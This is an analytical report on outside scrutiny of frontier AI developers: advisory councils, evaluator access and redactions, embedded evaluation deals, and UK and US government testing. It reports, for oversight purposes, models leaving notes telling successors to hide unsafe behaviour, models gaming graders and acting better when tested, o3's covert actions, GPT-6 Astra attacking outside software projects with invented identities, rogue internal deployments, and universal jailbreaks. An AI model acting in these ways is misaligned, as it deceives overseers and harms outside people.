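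Advisers can make their objections public by resigning, but how much pressure this puts on the company depends on who notices. Nine of Axon's advisers resigned at once, which made the news. If the two missing members of OpenAI's council left in protest, they did so too quietly to put any pressure on the company. Advisers who sign strict confidentiality terms, or who depend on the company for research data, give up much of this leverage before they start.

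This evidence comes from a handful of cases, most of which became known because of a quarrel, a leak or a lawsuit, so advice that companies followed without controversy is probably under-represented.

### Are the advisers there for show?

Critics suspect that companies appoint councils to borrow the members' reputations, and the timing of OpenAI's announcements gives this some support. OpenAI announced its council while regulators were asking questions, and on the same day its chief executive promised a product that the council would oppose. In February 2026, OpenAI mentioned the council's help with a new feature, which alerts a friend or relative when a user may need support, in a post that also discussed lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. Readers of such a post learn that distinguished experts are involved, but not what those experts disagreed with.

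The usual reply is that much useful advice has to be private. Advisers may need to see unreleased products or users' conversations about suicide, and managers will ask fewer awkward questions if every answer might appear in a newspaper. The adult mode case partly supports this. All the council's members had opposed the feature, which the chief executive had personally announced, but without the leak the council would have looked idle or compliant. Other councils may also be objecting in private.

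But secrecy also let OpenAI benefit from the council's reputation for two months while it ignored the council's advice. A delayed annual record would solve much of this problem, as it would for the Frontier Model Forum's warnings. A company could list the questions it asked its advisers, what they recommended and what it did, leaving out personal data and anything that would help attackers.

The share of recommendations a company accepts is not enough to show how far it follows its experts' advice. A company might accept 16 of its council's 20 recommendations in a year, all about wording and help pages, and reject the four about whether to launch a product at all. It could then truthfully report that it follows 80% of its experts' advice. Readers would learn more from the four rejections, particularly if the company had to give its reasons and the advisers could add a reply.

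## What can outside evaluators see, publish and change?

Advisers mostly know what the company chooses to tell them, but outside evaluators can test a model and find problems that nobody mentioned. How much they find and whom they can tell depend on their agreement with the company. The team that became METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before release, and METR later warned against calling this work an audit. Confidentiality agreements barred it from telling outsiders what it had found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release. It also lacked access it needed, because OpenAI did not let it fine-tune GPT-4 (train the model further, which can bring out hidden abilities) or test the final version, which had overcome some of the earlier versions' limitations.

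### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access in terms of what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. It proposes three access levels (AL).

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
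|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also see some internal signals | A substantial amount | A release with much stronger abilities |
| AL3, "white box" | Inspect all the internal workings and fine-tune the model | Nearly everything relevant | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

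Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access and time for 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Grey-box access can include the probability the model gave each possible next word, which lets the evaluator estimate how likely the harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. Information about the developer's own tests also helps evaluators examine what the developer has not tested.

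Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design new tests and repeat any that gave odd results. But a long evaluation takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

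Developers also have security reasons to limit access. A skilled evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its output probabilities, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the word, so a developer could currently defend almost any level of access.

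### Risks that a finished model can hide

Evaluators with full access to a finished model can still learn little about how it behaved during training or what the company used it for before release. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who arrived after OpenAI had corrected this might never learn that it had happened, and might not detect it if the correction had only taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

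Models can also behave differently when they notice a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. An evaluator with only the finished model can't compare stages of training, but one with saved copies from several stages can see when this began and look for the reward that encouraged it.

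Some models, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, are never released to the public, and companies routinely use their newest models to work on their own code before outsiders can buy them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators who work inside a developer can observe a model's development, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to employees.

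### Four companies in one risk report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The companies also gave METR private information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

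METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down, and it expected the danger to grow substantially within months. METR drew its conclusions about all four companies together to avoid inviting comparisons between them, so customers and regulators could not use the report to find out which company had the weakest controls.

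Unlike in some earlier projects, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. Each company could still redact or anonymise private information about itself, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some redactions removed interesting supporting details without any note to readers.

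METR also let companies withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their private information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left, and the company with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave. The four that remained may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

METR acknowledges with unusual frankness that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the option to withdraw and how rarely it objected to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, as most careful researchers would. Its reluctance to challenge redactions is more troubling, because readers cannot tell what is missing. One reader of METR's summary commented that an evaluator needs the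 relationship more than the company does.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In October 2026, the week before Anthropic published its new terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and announced three tiers of access on 15 October.

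Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the virology test described earlier, is in this tier. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. METR, so far the only evaluator in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams.

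OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, will also test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

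| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Code, data and models relevant to the agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
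| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence | Its own conclusions, but nothing on internal-only models; redactions |

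The arrangements differ most in who decides what to investigate. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead from one system to another without first explaining why it falls within an agreed question. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI limits their access to agreed claims, models and periods. METR has somewhat more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and can examine saved copies of the model and records of suspected misbehaviour.

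Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives its staff six weeks, starting in early December, and access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the organisation cannot publish results about such models. If the internal model lied to its users twice as often as the released one, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report, even though the internal model might be a preview of the next product.

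The unredacted report will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. The committee could then rely less on company leaders for information, and may find an independent account of an unreleased model more useful than anything Transluce can publish.

### Altman's promise of "employee-like" access

On 12 September, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. He later described the evaluators' access as "employee-like". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

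Critics have focused on the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Messages can reveal doubts that never reach a formal document. An evaluator might read in a safety report that a test went well, then find in the messages that the engineers had argued about whether it worked.

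Apollo's rules would limit what it could do if an OpenAI engineer told one of its researchers at lunch that somebody had switched off a safety monitor for two days. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer as a contact, the researcher would have to involve the company before discussing the matter in any depth. To publish the claim, Apollo would have to establish it from other evidence, such as system records, or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions.

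There are fair reasons for requiring confirmation: the engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and a published rumour could unfairly damage the company. The right to report a refusal also makes it awkward for OpenAI to withhold an important fact. But the engineer cannot be sure that managers won't learn who spoke, and many people in that position would say nothing. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect them better. Evaluators could still look for documents before publishing anything they heard.

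OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside evaluators, said they had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The list OpenAI gave in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* partly supports her, since it includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. Few outside evaluators had seen as much a year earlier.

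The pledge was about employee-like access, though, and OpenAI has not provided it. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is quietly backing away from the pledge, because its announcement cited the White House Accord, which has weaker terms, and did not mention Altman's promise. It is too early to be sure, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, and Anthropic has given employee-like access to only one organisation so far. If OpenAI's next agreements still exclude Slack and private interviews, it will be much harder to believe that this was just a first phase.

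### What redactions can hide

Both companies keep a contractual right to redact material from an evaluator's published report. Anthropic used this right heavily in a separate project that began before METR's staff became embedded evaluators. In that project, METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new models.

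METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

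Inside access clearly improved this work. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 on the company's own index by including unreleased models, which only someone with access to them could have done. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. METR was also free to discount what staff told it. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

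The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so redacting it is more serious than redacting data that experts would all interpret the same way. Another expert might have concluded from the same data that the pace of AI R&D had risen by half, or that it had tripled.

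Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable up to a point, since publishing such details would work against slowing the industry down. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without seeing the material.

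The terms did give readers some protection. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second group of experts could also review the unredacted material in confidence. Readers would then no longer have to rely on a single organisation's judgement, and this would happen without making Anthropic's secrets any more public.

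### Who chooses and who pays

The developers choose their evaluators and can influence which individuals do the work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are sensible for people who will see valuable secrets, although a company could also use them to exclude its toughest critics. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

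Accenture has a more obvious conflict because of its joint business group with Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. On the day they announced this, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The researchers wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

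Other business can influence an evaluator even if the evaluation fee is fixed. If a consultancy earned $20 million a year from reviewing a developer's models and $200 million from helping clients use them, a damaging report would put far more than the review fee at risk. Accenture, however, is so large that it does not depend on any one client and could build up evaluation work quickly. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. The letter's condition on other business is stricter, and Accenture does not seem to meet it.

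METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks and other critics still question its independence, pointing to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field where the same few hundred people have studied together and worked for one another. METR's need for access may put more pressure on it than friendship or money, because an evaluator can't do much of its work if companies stop giving it access. METR admits that this need affected the Frontier Risk Report.

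According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might later be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work for OpenAI than outside scrutiny. If so, the work could still make the models safer, but its findings should carry less weight as public assurance.

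Staff who help evaluators can also lose their jobs. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, and that they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI published its terms, he wrote that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" an overpromise. This does not establish that the three were fired for supporting outside scrutiny, but their colleagues may become more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, particularly when OpenAI decides which of them the evaluator may approach.

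### What developers have changed

Outside evaluators can help a developer improve a model as well as criticise it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a way to reduce scheming. OpenAI trained its model o3 to consider written rules against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions, such as lying about its work or deliberately doing badly, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

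Part of that improvement may not be real, because models sometimes recognise tests. The researchers found that o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested than when it did not. Suppose the trained model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, but took covert actions in 4% of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.4% (10% of 4%), but the rate in ordinary work, where nothing looked like a test, would be 4%. That would still be better than 13%, so the training may well have helped, but the experiment does not show how much safer o3 would be in real use.

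METR has a longer record of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In its 2025 pilot, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, it read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument (METR, 2026).

The review of Anthropic's February 2026 report was much more critical. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey had too few participants and imprecise questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do the work on its own. METR's November findings suggest that the second objection was right, because Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled even though its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

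Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to publish that concern suggests it was not simply endorsing the company.

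Anthropic's response is less clear. When METR published its findings, McCandlish promised an internal analysis and new safety measures. By the end of November, the company had introduced the 14-day wait described earlier. The wait addresses the danger METR described, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so Anthropic might have introduced it anyway. METR's wider access for the August report is a more definite change, although McCandlish says the company had planned the project earlier in the year.

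SecureBio has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. That may be fair, since new partners need time to build trust, but it also means SecureBio is seeking better terms from the company while judging its work. No public evidence yet links SecureBio's reviews to a particular change in Claude.

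METR and Redwood Research found flaws affecting OpenAI's production safeguards in their summer 2026 exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws, but the reviewers told CNA that they had not verified this. Developers could include a short return visit in every agreement so that evaluators can check fixes instead of relying on the company's word.

### Audits required by law

All these rights come from contracts, and a developer can decline to renew a contract after an unwelcome report. Several legislative proposals would strengthen evaluators' position. Illinois's SB 315 would require outside audits of frontier developers. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

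If a law requires developers to commission an audit but doesn't require auditors to register, a developer can hire the friendliest firm it can find. A registration rule alone would let developers avoid registered auditors by not commissioning an audit. A state with both rules would still need to decide what makes an auditor independent, and Accenture's work for Anthropic would be an early test of any definition.

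Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and the developers of certified models would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damaged property. That would give even a reluctant company a reason to take part. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, the most lenient one might attract the most business, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general removing careless certifiers. Injured people would also find it harder to win compensation, which is a serious drawback if the certificates turn out to mean little.

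The effect of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would depend on when a model counts as new and must go to independent evaluators. If the duty began only shortly before release, evaluators would miss behaviour that appears during training, as well as models that a company uses only internally. Amodei's proposal for compulsory embedded evaluators comes closer to covering both. A law could also require evaluators to send their unredacted reports to a regulator, which could check the evidence without publishing details that would help the company's competitors.

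## What does testing by government institutes before release achieve?

CAISI and UK AISI are taxpayer-funded but otherwise work much like private evaluators, which test models on terms that the developer agrees to by contract. The US and UK governments announced the two bodies in November 2023 as "AI safety institutes". CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help companies make their systems more secure.

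CAISI and UK AISI are not regulators, and they cannot demand a model, set binding rules or block a release. If a developer ignores their findings, they can only tell the rest of the government or the public. A medicines regulator, by contrast, can demand a company's data, refuse to license a drug and take action against anyone who sells it anyway.

### What governments know that companies don't

To judge whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and governments classify many of them. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that identifies dangerous nuclear conversations. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company already runs the classifier on conversations with Claude,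 and early data suggest it works well.

CAISI can test models in classified settings and consult the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the US government. Intelligence officers and military planners know which attacks hostile states are trying, which helps testers decide what to look for.

Governments have less of an advantage in testing for ordinary hacking skills. Irregular, a private security laboratory, needed no secret intelligence to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose release began in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

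### From agreement to publication

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. NIST announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and planned from the start to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers and said it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. UK AISI has announced its own partnerships with some of the same companies.

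| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Work with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration |
| Anthropic | 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research agreement, expanded in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Partnership announced in May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | None publicly announced |

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies' agreements meant that every major US frontier laboratory was taking part, although this count left out Meta. All agreements with CAISI are voluntary and allow tests before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

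The developer then gives the testers early access, often to versions with some or all safeguards removed. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are blocking it. In 2025 OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the private reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. Anthropic gave both institutes live scores from its classifiers so they could see how close each attack came to succeeding.

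The testers then try to establish what the model could help a criminal do without its safeguards, how hard those safeguards are to defeat, and whether the model misbehaves unprompted. The results depend partly on how much computing power is available. UK AISI found in 2026 that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the usual limit. Testing also carries risks. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a UK AISI exercise in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations.

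The institute reports its findings privately to the company. The company decides what to fix, and the testers may then attack the new version. During their 2025 work, OpenAI and UK AISI staff met about once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes at critical times.

Publication is the last and least predictable step. The developer may summarise the results in a system card, a document about a model's safety that it publishes at launch. The institute may publish its own account, as the two institutes did jointly for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. Sometimes neither publishes anything, and outsiders may not know that the model was tested.

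### Flaws found and repaired in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with both institutes on 12 September 2025. The accounts contain the best public evidence that government testing changes what developers do.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a customer's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

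In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by attacking them, and it sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change its software, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found several kinds of weakness in the company's classifiers, both before and after release, and that it repaired some of them. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic gave less detail than OpenAI, with no total number of flaws and no repair times, so readers can't compare the two companies' responses.

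Both accounts come from companies describing a partnership they want to continue, and NIST refers its readers to these accounts for the details. Still, OpenAI identifies a product and the testers, and reports the number of flaws and how long they took to fix. That is more than the Frontier Model Forum has published about any warning between its members.

The clearest example, however, is of testing after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system, but it attacked the released product, so the flaws it found were in software that customers could already use. UK AISI began work before the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and continued through both. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch. The 2025 evidence supports this, because testers who stayed involved could learn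 how the safeguards worked and attack the repairs.

Some of the flaws might never have harmed anyone. During UK AISI's testing, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and gave the testers information that criminals would not have. Fixing flaws that only a well-informed expert could find probably does more to stop a hostile state than to stop an ordinary criminal.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

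UK AISI has also measured how long its experts take to defeat a model's safeguards. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in another released six months later. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

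Having to spend seven hours developing an attack is a real obstacle for an amateur, particularly if the company notices the failed attempts. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, developing such an attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

But the 40-fold increase can't be credited to government testing alone. The figure comes from comparing two models, and there is no similar model that the institutes didn't test, so it's unclear what would have happened without their testing. Developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons and paying others to try to break them. OpenAI's 2025 campaigns to test its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of work in addition to UK AISI's.

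Astra shows how much a developer can achieve with its own methods. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10% of requests and Astra refused 98%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against attacks generated by other AI models. The comparison overstates the improvement, because OpenAI chose attacks designed to defeat earlier models, but the improvement is still large.

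The measurement also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, experts may need fewer hours even if the safeguards are as strong as before.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company based this rating on its own investigation, in which Astra broke into a browser and a hardened operating system.

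Before the release, UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders to finish a task. It gave the model very difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. In some runs it invented identities and offered developers useful code to win their trust before trying to slip in malicious code. Other AI models simulated the developers and their systems, so nobody was harmed.

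OpenAI's own tests gave a much better impression. At launch, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security company Socket. Socket points out that the announcement left out the UK findings, although the system card included them. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be right. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test might have thought the problem was solved, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders design their own tests.

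The UK result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had recognised the simulation, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves with customers. However, UK AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real unauthorised actions.

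UK AISI also studied whether people could still supervise Astra. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. UK AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. For Sol, the equivalent was problems that take people under 4 minutes. Astra could also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. These abilities could help a model hide what it is doing, but UK AISI did not test whether Astra could avoid detection by a monitor. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have helped to answer that question.

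None of these findings seems to have altered the release. OpenAI judged that Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within security limits, and released it while UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the simulated attacks. OpenAI did add a system that monitors for unauthorised actions when customers use Astra. This addresses the same danger, but OpenAI says it added the system because of its experience using Astra internally.

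UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. It had found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary of the test left out this comparison, so customers who had to decide in early September whether to trust Astra with their systems could read about the 60 attacks but not how Astra compared with earlier models.

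The US government was among the first to test Astra, according to the personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), but neither CAISI nor OpenAI appears to have published any results.

### Has a test ever stopped a release?

No institute's test result is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. The closest case is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but the model was already on sale, and the withdrawal followed a warning from Amazon, not an institute's test. CAISI's later test of the new safeguards may have helped end the suspension.

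Some delays may have stayed private, because a developer that spends two extra weeks fixing a flaw has little reason to announce that a government found it. Many flaws can also be fixed without delaying the launch, particularly if testing starts months before it. The lack of a publicly known delay is therefore weak evidence that the institutes have no influence, but it suggests that they rarely, if ever, stop a company that is determined to launch.

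A government can delay an institute's testing more easily than the institute can delay a company's release. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly adds that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly wrote.

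### Time, money and political direction

Short tests can miss rare behaviour, whoever runs them. With time for only 100 runs instead of 500, UK AISI would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing Astra attack outsiders under the stricter instructions. Longer tests also leave time to investigate strange results. UK AISI was still investigating one when OpenAI released Astra.

CAISI's resources are a concern because five developers now release models every few months. Some of the people planning the industry's standards authority doubted that CAISI had enough. Experts from other agencies can help, but they have other jobs. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that one of its directors was forced out after four days. An institute that politicians can easily close or reorganise will find it harder to recruit specialists, whom AI companies would pay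 far more.

Political direction may affect what CAISI tests and what it says. CAISI works under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department tests Anthropic's models and restricted one of them in June. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that he told Axios in September that he trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked". There is no public evidence that he has interfered with a test, but a developer might reasonably fear that its relations with the administration will affect how officials use the results.

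Publishing the criteria in advance would reduce that fear. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* covered reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the framework the administration completed in August was voluntary and concerned models' hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it. Some details of a hacking test should stay secret, but publishing the test's length and the rules for reporting results would not help an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence, and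 outsiders have to take an unpublished framework on faith.

### Would compulsion cost candour?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that a power to block releases would make developers more guarded. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes unprotected models, internal policies and details of their safeguards, probably more than a law would have required. If any flaw could delay a launch, a company's lawyers might insist on approving every document and meeting. The two flaws CAISI found might then have taken weeks to fix instead of a day. Laws also go out of date quickly, whereas CAISI wrote its agreements to be flexible as models change.

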